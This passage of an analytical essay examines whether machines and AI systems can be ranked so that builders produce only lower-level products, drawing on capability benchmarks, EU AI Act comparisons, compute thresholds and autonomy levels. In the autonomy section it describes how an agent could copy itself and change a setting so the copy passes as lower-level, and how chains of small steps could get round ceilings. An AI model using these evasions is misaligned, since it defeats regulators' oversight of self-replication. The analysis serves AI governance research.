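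The missing step seems to be just taking the gripper off again. Most people would not call that building, and it leaves the number of robots unchanged. Still, it turns one machine into another, and the theory does not distinguish that from building a new one.

Another of the nine machines is a robot hanging on the hooks of an assembly station. Nothing is wrong with it, but it has rank 0, the same as a bare chassis, because it can't build anything while it hangs there. Once another robot takes it down, it becomes an ordinary robot of full rank.

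No general method can fill in the table for software. A program can be written to run another program and print a copy of itself once that program stops. It has full rank if the other program stops and rank 0 if it doesn't. A method that could find the rank of any program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. *On self-replication and the halting problem* (Sayama, 2006) draws a fundamental connection between the halting problem and the self-replication of living systems.

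The proof does not rule out finding the rank of particular programs, and a regulator could require programs to be simple enough to analyse. A builder that can write arbitrary code is much harder to rank. It could produce programs that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can even list all the rows of the table.

Tests can easily show that a machine's rank is high, but not that it is low. A machine that builds a working copy of itself in front of an inspector has full rank. One that fails may have needed clearer instructions or different tools. Most of the AI systems that Pan and colleagues tested did not copy themselves, but this does not prove that they can't. This limits the use of such tests to a regulator, who needs to know that the product's rank is low. Description length has the reverse limitation, since a low value is easier to show than a high one.

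### Rank depends on what is on the shelf

A machine's rank also depends on its supplies. Suppose every workshop needs a special controller chip, which only people can make and nothing else in the example uses. If people stop supplying the chip, the workshop can still build a factory machine but not another workshop. The depot can build nothing, so it drops from full rank to 0. No machine has full rank any longer, although the machines themselves have not changed. The workshop's number is still 3, but this now means that its descendants end after three generations, whereas before it meant that they could continue forever.

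Menezes and Kabamba point out that adding machines or resources can instead raise a system's rank, because a machine that used to build nothing may now have what it needs to build something. For example, Lee and Chirikjian's robot can copy itself from ready-made subsystems, but presumably not from sheet metal and copper wire.

Ellery and Eiben propose using this dependence as a safeguard for their lunar machine. It would need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so people on Earth could stop it replicating by refusing to send any. The machine would have a high rank while deliveries continued and a low one afterwards. A regulator could probably check deliveries more easily than the machine's design, at least while there is only one supplier. A certificate of rank would have to list the supplies the inspector assumed, and it would lapse if another supplier began selling the missing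 item.

The theory is less helpful about quantities, because it assumes an inexhaustible supply of each resource. If a warehouse held a hundred controller chips, the workshops could build only a hundred more workshops. That number is neither zero nor infinite, but generation rank, as Menezes and Kabamba define it, does not account for a limited stock. Menezes and Kabamba leave the question of how much of a resource a system needs to future work.

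### Two nanofactories

*Self-replicating machines and risk*, published by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, uses a thought experiment to contrast a machine's ability to reproduce with its capability. It compares two versions of a hypothetical factory that makes products out of tiny standard components called nanoblocks.

- The acetylene factory takes in cylinders of fairly pure acetylene, possibly with other refined chemicals. It makes nanoblocks from them and then puts the nanoblocks together.
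- The block factory takes in cassettes of finished nanoblocks and only puts them together.

The block factory has perhaps 10% of the acetylene factory's functionality. Since it is so much simpler, engineers would be more likely to find a way to make it entirely out of nanoblocks, and then it could copy itself. The acetylene factory can't copy itself because its lower levels are fixed machinery for making nanoblocks, and a version that could also build all of that machinery would need perhaps 100 times as much mechanism. It can, however, make a block factory. Neither machine can make an acetylene factory, and both can make the same range of other things.

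Now apply the descending rule with capability as the scale. Judged by the work it does, the acetylene factory is far more capable, so a block factory counts as lower and the acetylene factory may build one. The rule has then let through a product that can replicate, from a builder that could not. If the block factory carries the same rule, it may not copy itself, because a copy is not lower. But it has the ability, and again only obedience holds it back. (The post adds that the block factory is the more capable of the two from a user's point of view, so even the ranking by capability is open to dispute.)

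Generation rank covers this case. The block factory can build another block factory, and the acetylene factory can build another acetylene factory, so both have full rank, though perhaps neither can build the other's kind. If these two are the only machines in the system, the sets never shrink and both have the number 0. The gripper also had 0, but because it could build nothing, so the numbers can't be compared between systems.

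The post concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse. In its example, Iran's government gets hold of one of each factory and tries to develop full nanotechnology. The acetylene factory would help more because, although it cannot copy itself, it contains the means of making nanoblocks from simple chemicals. Generation rank also fails to identify the more helpful factory, because it ranks the two equally.

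The argument is persuasive about abuse but weaker about accidents, because a government that studies a captured machine is not an example of runaway copying. For accidents, the feedstock matters more. As the post points out, both factories need containers that the user has to buy, so neither could spread beyond the places where someone supplied them. That supports the claim that the ability to replicate is not dangerous in itself, but it also means that any ranking of the two factories is incomplete without a description of their surroundings. If nanoblock cassettes became as common as printer paper, the block factory could multiply almost anywhere. If a single adapted acetylene factory were the only source of nanoblocks, the number of block factories could grow only as fast as that machine made blocks, since nothing could build a second acetylene factory.

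### The mother robot

The "mother robot" in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) is a real builder of low rank. It is an industrial arm that designed 500 small crawling machines and assembled them from two kinds of cube. Active cubes were 6 cm across and contained a motor, a battery, a small controller and a radio link, while passive cubes were 3 cm blocks of wood. The arm took cubes from a storage grid, turned them and stuck them together with hot glue.

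The designs improved through a form of artificial selection:

1. A computer kept a "genome" for each crawler, with one to five genes. Each gene described one cube: its type, its position and, if it had a motor, how the motor should move.
2. The arm built ten crawlers and put them in a test area one at a time. A camera measured how far each one travelled in four or eight seconds.
3. The designs of the fastest crawlers went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the rest by altering, adding or deleting a gene, or by joining genes from two parents. Faster crawlers were more likely to become parents.
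4. The arm built and tested the next ten, and so on for ten generations.

Brodbeck and colleagues ran this process five times under different conditions. The speeds here are averages for the three best crawlers in the first and last generations.

| Conditions | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | 1.6 | 2.9 | 81% |
| Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 | 123% |
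| Carpet, with fixed motor settings | 3.1 | 6.2 | 100% |
| Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 | 139% |
| Soft foam, with proven starting designs and human help | 5.0 | 7.2 | 44% |

The individual figures are rough because the same design could perform differently between tests, but speed rose in all five runs. Some of the gain came from new body shapes and ways of moving, not just from adjusting the motors.

The arm's own limits restricted what it could make. Its gripper could hold at most 550 g, or three motor cubes. A crawler had to fit within 30 cm in each direction and stand unaided at every stage of assembly. In the last run, people steadied unstable crawlers, and the shapes became more varied. People also took the crawlers apart by hand after testing and cleaned off the glue.

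None of the crawlers could become a builder. They had no gripper or glue supply, and the genomes that served as their plans stayed on the computer. In the World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?*, Iida calls them "too simple and restricted to become mothers themselves", though he sees no reason why later ones could not. If the crawlers count as machines, the mother has generation rank 1 and all 500 of its products have rank 0, regardless of speed.

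Although Brodbeck and colleagues describe ten generations, the same arm built every crawler, so no line of machines was longer than two. Unlike the robots that Morosoph feared, these crawlers evolved without being able to reproduce, because their builder kept the records and chose the parents. A descending rule based on generation rank would have allowed all of them, and it would also have allowed products that were improving at a more dangerous task.

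## Can capability tests show that one AI is below another?

A regulator who wants to limit what products can do, as well as what they can build, would need to rank machines by capability. IDAIS's red line on creating new AI systems already relies on such a comparison. Developers and outside groups already do much of the testing for software. They run AI models through large sets of standard tasks, called benchmarks, and publish the scores.

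### Two systems, five skills

Suppose an AI system has trained a second one, and an inspector scores both out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| Skill | Builder | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 90 | 60 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 60 |
| Writing software | 80 | 70 |
| Answering customers | 85 | 60 |
| Training AI models | 40 | 65 |

The most cautious inspector would call the product lower only if it scored below its builder on every skill. If the builder's scores are b₁ to b₅ and the product's are p₁ to p₅, that means pᵢ < bᵢ for every i. This is a strict order, because no system scores below itself and transitivity holds for each skill separately. But the order is only partial, so it leaves some pairs of systems unranked. The product in the table is behind on four skills and ahead on the fifth, so neither system is lower, and the descending rule forbids the product. That is the right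 result if the concern is AI systems building better AI systems.

A looser version would let the product tie with its builder on some skills, as long as it was worse on at least one and better on none. This is also a strict order, but it would count a near copy that is slightly worse at translation as lower-level, much as the complexity scale did with a humanoid robot that had one screw fewer.

How many pairs go unranked depends on the number of skills and how closely their scores are correlated. If the five skills were independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems would lead on all of them is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in sixteen, and the other fifteen pairs would be unranked. Real scores are correlated, since a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at writing software. But even if every two skills have a correlation of 0.9, which is very high, and scores follow a bell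 curve, about three pairs in ten still go unranked. The share is larger among systems of similar overall ability, which are the pairs a regulator would argue about, because a small lead in one skill is enough to prevent a ranking.

Researchers who analyse published scores find more than one kind of ability in them. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rates AI models and humans on four skills instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. It also cites an earlier analysis of AI models alone, which found a second pattern besides general capability, called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

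Ranking on every skill works even worse for tools, because people mostly make tools to do something better than they can themselves. A language model can write a short program that multiplies twenty-digit numbers without error, even though the model may get the answers wrong unaided. It can also write a chess program that plays better than it does. A rule that demands a lower score on every skill would therefore forbid most useful tools. A regulator could instead test only a few dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers or training AI models. The multiplication program would then pass, but nobody would be checking any skill left off the list.

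### Adding the scores up

An inspector who wants to rank every pair can combine the scores into a single number:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅,

where s₁ to s₅ are a system's scores and the weights w are positive and add up to one. With equal weights, the builder in the table gets 75 and the product gets 63. The product is comfortably lower, and the rule allows it. It is also 25 points better at training AI models than the system that trained it.

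The ranking depends on the choice of weights. If training AI models counts for 60% of the total and the other skills for 10% each, the product scores 64 and the builder 57.5. A product ranks lower under every choice of weights only if it leads on no skill, because enough weight on a skill where it leads would reverse the order.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more sophisticated single number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates it from results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two statistical frameworks behind it. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams, and Bayesian modelling builds uncertainty into the results. The calculation estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with a slope α that sets how sharply scores rise as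 capability does. The score to expect is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the benchmark's slope, α, is 0.1, a model ten points above that level should score about 73% and a model ten points below it about 27%. Epoch AI notes that models are likely to reach the top of a benchmark quickly when its slope is steep, while a benchmark with a shallow slope can be used to distinguish models over a wider range of capability.

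The index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 on its medium setting, from 2025, at 150. The statistical model determines the size of the steps in between, and a point doesn't stand for a fixed amount of capability. *General capability*, a forum post about why AI progress has no good vertical axis, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Uneven steps don't affect a rule based only on which of two machines scores lower, but they matter if the rule allows a margin.

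According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, a model can also get a score from any subset of the benchmarks, and Anthropic used its own version of the index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. This is convenient for a developer with incomplete results, but it means that a builder and its product can both have respectable scores when neither has taken the one test that matters to an inspector.

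### How long a task can it finish?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in a more natural unit, the time a human expert needs to complete a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in expert time, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert ten hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner. METR also publishes an 80% horizon.

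To find a model's horizon, METR gives it software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Which of two models ranks lower can therefore depend on the success rate an inspector requires. If the builder's horizons are ten hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, and the product's are eight hours and two hours, the product is lower at 50% but higher at 80%. An inspector worried about occasional impressive successes would use the 50% figure, while one worried about a machine completing a long plan without mistakes would use the 80% figure.

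Both figures are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists several reasons:

- There are only about 230 tasks, from one second to a little over 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. The kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length have a lot of influence. The confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.
- The curve is very sensitive to how models perform on very easy tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

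If the true horizons of a builder and its product may each be half or double the estimate, the inspector needs a wide gap between the estimates to be confident that the product's horizon is shorter. If the errors are independent, the product's estimated horizon would have to be less than about three-eighths of its builder's. A smaller gap might be enough in practice, because both systems attempt the same tasks and so share some of the error.

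The uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models, because they complete most of the longest tasks and few remain that could distinguish them. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. A machine could be several times more capable than its builder on this measure, and their intervals could still overlap.

The measure also changes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added tasks, fixed or removed others that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and switched to different testing software. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models measured under the first version. The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals, which is reassuring, but each one moved somewhat. A product tested under version 1.1 might therefore score below a builder tested under version 1 only because the version changed. An inspector would have to retest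 both machines on the same version, which requires keeping the builder, or at least a working copy of it.

### Contests can go round in a circle

Besides comparing scores, an inspector could set two machines against each other, for instance with one defending a computer network and the other attacking it, and call the one that loses more often lower-level. This method can give the wrong answer even when every contest is fair and the inspector runs thousands of them.

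Three dice show why. Each has three numbers, with every number on two of the six faces:

- A has 2, 4 and 9.
- B has 1, 6 and 8.
- C has 3, 5 and 7.

When A plays B, there are nine equally likely pairs of numbers. A's 9 beats all three of B's numbers, and its 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, so A wins five times in nine. B's 8 beats all of C's numbers and its 6 beats the 3 and the 5, so B also wins five times in nine against C. But C's 5 and 7 each beat A's 2 and 4, and its 3 beats the 2, so C wins five times in nine against A, even though A beats B and B beats C more often than not.

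If these were machines, A could build B, B could build C, and C could build A. Each product would be weaker than its builder in a direct contest, yet the third generation would be the original machine again. Sitaker's two robots run into the same problem, and direct contests don't rule it out because "usually loses to" is not transitive.

Ratings like those used in chess would hide the circle. They give every player a number and predict results from the differences, so they always produce a ranking. In *General capability*, a player with a one-unit lead should win 73% of the time, and one with a two-unit lead 88%. If A were rated above B and B above C, A would have to be even further above C, but C beats A. The only ratings that treat the three dice alike are equal, as are their average scores, which are all 5. A descending rule based on average scores would forbid all three steps, because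 a product level with its builder is not lower, while a rule based on who wins would allow them.

Results in real games involving AI programs can form circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won most of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, by exploiting its blind spots. Human amateurs could easily beat the new program, though they would normally have no chance against KataGo. In 2020, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind had argued that many games have a great many circles among middling players and few among the very best. If they are right, contests might rank the most capable machines fairly well. The Go result is a reason to doubt this, since KataGo was part of a circle despite being far stronger than the amateurs who could beat its attacker.

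A compromise between the two earlier rules has the same problem, even without contests. An inspector might find "lower on every skill" too strict and call a product lower if it is behind on most skills. Suppose three systems score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three skills. The first is ahead of the second on two skills, the second is ahead of the third on two, and the third is ahead of the first on two, so each system counts as lower than one of the others.

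### Twenty small steps

Because no test is exact, a lenient inspector might approve a machine that scores up to one point above its builder, since a difference that small could be chance. Each approval looks reasonable on its own, but if every generation uses the whole allowance, after twenty generations the newest machine scores twenty points above the first. On the Epoch index, that is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

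If the first builder scores s₀ and each machine may score up to ε above its builder, the limit for generation n is s₀ + nε, which rises with every generation. "Within one point of" resembles "lower than" at any single step, but it isn't transitive, so, like the dice, it can't keep scores from rising along a line of machines.

One remedy is to compare every product with the same fixed reference machine instead of with its builder. If the reference machine scores r, a product of any generation may score at most r + ε, so the allowance applies once instead of twenty times. However, the rule no longer strictly requires descent, because a product may score higher than its builder as long as neither exceeds r + ε. A regulator who wants both a fixed limit and descent can require each product to be below its builder and below the reference machine.

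The other remedy is to require a product to score below its builder by a clear margin. If each measured score can be wrong by up to e points, the builder may be e points worse than its score and the product e points better. An inspector can therefore be sure that the product is lower only if it scores more than 2e points below its builder. With an error of up to one point, a product at 73 would pass against a builder at 76, but one at 74 or 75 would not.

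However, random errors rarely have a firm limit, and testing more products makes it more likely that one will pass by mistake. Suppose the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and a product's true score is two points above the ceiling. That product will pass a single test about 2% of the time. If a builder makes a hundred such products and the inspector tests each one once, about two will pass, and those are the ones that will go on to build. This can happen even without deliberate distortion of scores, which is a separate danger.

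### A legal test: "similarly safe or safer"

European law already uses such comparisons, though for a different purpose. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

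That chapter requires an extensive assessment of each of the most advanced models, and it makes some exceptions for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, apply the test separately to each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

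1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than the reference model's or equal to them, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in their design, tendencies, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially greater.

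The benchmark condition is very close to ranking on every skill. It requires every relevant score to be no higher than the comparison model's, so one high score cannot be offset by low scores elsewhere. For loss of control, the relevant benchmarks would presumably include tests of self-replication and AI research, since the chapter lists both as possible sources of risk. But equal scores also pass, so an exact copy qualifies. That makes sense in a rule about how much testing a model needs, but the condition would fail as a descending rule because it would permit unlimited copying.

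The chapter also lets a developer disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase risk, which makes the test more lenient. It then makes the test stricter by telling developers to allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but it doesn't specify how wide. If the new model scores half a point higher on one benchmark, a developer could call the difference negligible, and a cautious evaluator could answer that the safety margin requires a lower score. The text doesn't settle which of them is right. A fixed number might be no better, though, because half a point can matter far more on one benchmark than on another.

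### What may serve as the reference

Under the Code, a reference model must meet three conditions, but it doesn't have to be the model that built the new one. First, either it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report. Second, the developer must know enough about it, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

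A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the idea with Anthropic's three model sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If a company trains all three together, shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can rely on that work for Sonnet as well.

This arrangement protects against drift if each comparison goes back to a model that went through the whole assessment. A developer can then raise the ceiling only by putting a stronger model through the full process. It is less clear whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can serve as the reference for the next one. If an assessment with exemptions counts as complete, a developer could again take the twenty small steps, keeping each model within a negligible margin of the one before. The AI Office could object to such a chain under the requirement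 that there be no other grounds for concern, but the wording doesn't directly rule it out. There is some protection if a reference model loses its status, because the developer then has six months to find another reference for the models that depended on it or to complete the parts of the assessment they had skipped.

A developer who uses the provision must justify doing so in the model's report to the AI Office. The developer then does not have to use independent external evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of the report. This leaves fewer outsiders who might notice if the comparison is wrong.

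The same chapter contains a cruder comparison. A developer does not have to protect a model against theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anybody can download. The exemption makes some sense, because a thief could download the better model instead. But the Code doesn't specify whether inferior means worse on every skill or worse overall, and the two definitions would give different answers for the two models in the table above. A model can also become inferior without changing, when someone publishes a stronger open model.

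None of these conditions seems to have changed in 2026. In September the European Commission's page still presented the July 2025 Code and mentioned no revision. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. But Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some of these requests covered independent external evaluations, so developers who have skipped these evaluations may soon have to defend their comparisons.

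Another possible reference, a competitor's system, came up in July when signatories met the AI Office. Some developers' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer consider going further if competitors may already be deploying unsafe systems. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* records the AI Office's view that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Caution makes sense because two companies that each used the other as their reference could keep taking on more risk indefinitely.

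### One-third of the computing power

Regulators can also measure the computing power used to modify a model instead of testing its capabilities. The European Commission (2025) did this in guidelines that accompany the Code. As Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible as a provider when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other models.

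The rule is easy to check for anyone with access to the computing records. But it measures computing power, and the guidelines only assume that using a lot of it significantly changes what the model can do. A clever training method could produce a large gain with very little computing power, a possibility Conitzer raised about AI systems that train other AI systems. Drift is also a risk, because four companies could each modify the previous company's model using 30% of the original computing power. Together they would have used more than it took to train the original, but none of them would have crossed the threshold unless somebody added the amounts together.

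The threshold also applies only to developers other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that later development by the original provider belongs to the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. If an AI system inside a company spent a year improving its own successor's training, this rule would not measure how far the result had moved from the starting point. The company's other duties, including risk assessment, would continue. As of September 2026, the Commission's page about the Code included no announcement of changes to the guidelines.

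### A waiting period for stronger models

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a rule that also depends on ranking models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation on the most advanced AI, including a speed limit on AI systems that help to build better ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes this limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and critics say his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

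Unlike a descending rule, the waiting period lets AI systems build systems above their own level, provided there is a delay. But if it applies only to models that are much stronger than earlier ones, someone has to define "much stronger" and choose the tests and the model used for comparison. If the law set the threshold at five points on an index and compared each model with the one before, a company could advance four points at a time and never wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that had served a waiting period would prevent this, because two four-point steps would add up to eight. The company would still have an interest in which skills the index counted. Amodei calls the plan an early outline, so it would be unfair to expect these details already.

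Anthropic's own version does not require anyone to show that one model is stronger than another, because it applies to every new model. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company has introduced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains each new model, during which it may not use that model for research on the next one's capabilities. Somebody still has to decide when a model is new. Under the definition in the EU's guidelines, a company could go on improving a single model for years without triggering the wait.

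## Do levels of autonomy put builders and products in order?

Autonomy, the last of the four candidate scales, measures how much a machine does without anybody's involvement, whereas capability tests measure what it can do once somebody has given it a task. Engineers have been numbering levels of autonomy for nearly fifty years, so a regulator would not have to invent a scale. But most of these levels describe how a machine and a person divide a job between them, so it isn't obvious that they can rank one machine below another.

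### Four ways to number autonomy

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces later scales back to this one.

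Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied levels of automation separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An airport scanner that flags suspicious bags is highly automated in the first two, but a guard still decides which bags to open and opens them. Designers choose the levels while planning a system, partly on evidence about how people cope with it, such as whether the operator becomes overloaded or complacent. The levels are meant for deciding what to automate and how far, not for ranking machines.

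The best-known levels of autonomy cover only driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 for no automation to 5 for a car that can drive itself wherever a person could. At level 2 the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3 the driver must be ready to take over when the system signals, and at level 4 the system needs no driver but works only in limited conditions, such as on certain roads. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on a motorway and level 4 in a car park.

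Manufacturers assign the level based on what they designed the feature to do, because nobody can write a complete set of tests to identify it. When the US Department of Transportation adopted the levels in 2016, it told manufacturers to determine their own and said the road safety regulator would advise them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The levels are numbered, but officially they name different arrangements and don't rank them. A level 4 shuttle on a fenced track can use much simpler technology than a level 3 car needs on open roads in bad weather. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a gap between how clear the levels are and what the people who use them understand, though they think a clearly better scheme would be hard to devise.

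The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to measure autonomy instead. Its *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) scores a machine on the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its surroundings and its independence from people. Evaluators break a mission into small tasks, score each task on measures such as the share of time a person spends intervening, and combine the scores using weights. In the draft table for independence, a person interacts with the machine 66–95% of the time at level 1, 36–65% at level 4, 6–35% at level 7 and hardly at all at level 10.

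A washing machine needs nobody during a wash, but few people would call it highly autonomous, so independence has to be considered with the other two scores. Unlike the driving levels, these scores are meant for comparing machines, though they are awkward to combine. Scores of (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) all add up to 15, and Huang and colleagues thought a single number would probably be too simple. They also left open whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a vehicle that needs no operator.

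For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does. In their example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

1. As an operator, the user plans the research and the agent helps on request, for instance by suggesting search terms.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time.
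3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission, such as at a login screen.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

The developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body then certify the highest level at which the agent can operate, after examining the developer's evidence and running private tests. In these tests, the agent first attempts tasks alone, then with increasing help from a user until it succeeds often enough. The amount of help it needs determines its certified level. A higher level means less user involvement, but Feng and colleagues stress that it doesn't mean a better agent.

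### A car plant and a tool that waits

Suppose the fixed robot arms in a car plant help to build self-driving cars. A basic welding arm repeats a programmed path even if the wrong car body arrives, so it may weld where there is no metal. The finished car uses sensors to monitor the road and determine when to brake. It ranks well above the arms under ISO's definition of autonomy, which depends on sensing and the current state. A descending rule based on autonomy would therefore forbid the arms from doing ordinary factory work on these cars.

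Other definitions don't help much. The driving levels can't compare the welding arm with the car, because the arm doesn't drive. If the inspector counts only independence from people, the arm may rank higher, because it can work a whole shift without help while the car sometimes needs a remote operator. The rule would then allow the factory, but the same measure would also rank a washing machine above the car.

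Some engineers reject levels altogether. An opinion piece in eVTOL News, an aviation publication, argues that a machine either performs a given task autonomously or has supervision, with nothing in between. An inspector who accepted this could list the tasks each machine performs unsupervised, and call a product lower if its list had only some of the tasks on its builder's list and no others. Only the arm's list includes welding and only the car's includes driving, so neither list contains the other. The two machines are therefore unranked, and the rule still forbids the car.

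A manufacturer could get round the ban by making the arms more autonomous. If the arms could inspect each body, plan their own welds and order their own parts, they might rank above the car and be allowed to build it. The rule is meant to guard against runaway machines, but it would give the manufacturer a reason to remove supervision from the builder.

The rule would also permit some products that ought to worry a regulator. Suppose an AI agent that works for weeks without supervision writes a program that can break into almost any computer network. The program does nothing until a user types in an address. It is at the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale and its builder is at the top, so the rule allows it. Feng and colleagues define a user as any human or AI that makes the initial request, so the agent could build the tool and then operate it.

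### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can decide how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. In their example, a research assistant agent has the same model, tools, computer and request at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unsupervised if its task is simple enough. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it may process figures all day without supervision.

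*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction and treats reversibility as a matter of agency. A person's approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. If the mobile robot in the running example assembles something dangerous, the product is just as dangerous when a supervisor has approved the assembly.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues see a closer link between autonomy and capability. They suggest that AI systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their general capabilities advance, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions. The two views are compatible if capability limits how much autonomy a system can handle well and developers choose a level within that limit. The certification tests proposed by Feng and colleagues measure a mixture of capability and the developers' choice. An agent designed to run unsupervised would get a low level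 if it kept failing, because it would need a lot of help to pass.

If autonomy is a choice, an agent can easily disguise a copy of itself as a lower-level machine. A level 5 agent could copy itself completely and set the copy to ask for approval before important actions. The copy would have the same model and tools, but it would be at level 4 and so lower than its builder. The humanoid robot with one screw fewer was physically different from its builder, but someone could turn this copy back into a level 5 agent by changing a setting.

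The difference in level may also matter little in practice. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. A safety test that requires the agent to act alone would flag only the level 5 agent, but the risks are similar if a user will readily approve.

One response is to rate several properties at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), the complexity of its goals, and the generality of its abilities. Each runs from 0 to 5. They rated four systems from descriptions of how they work:

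| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

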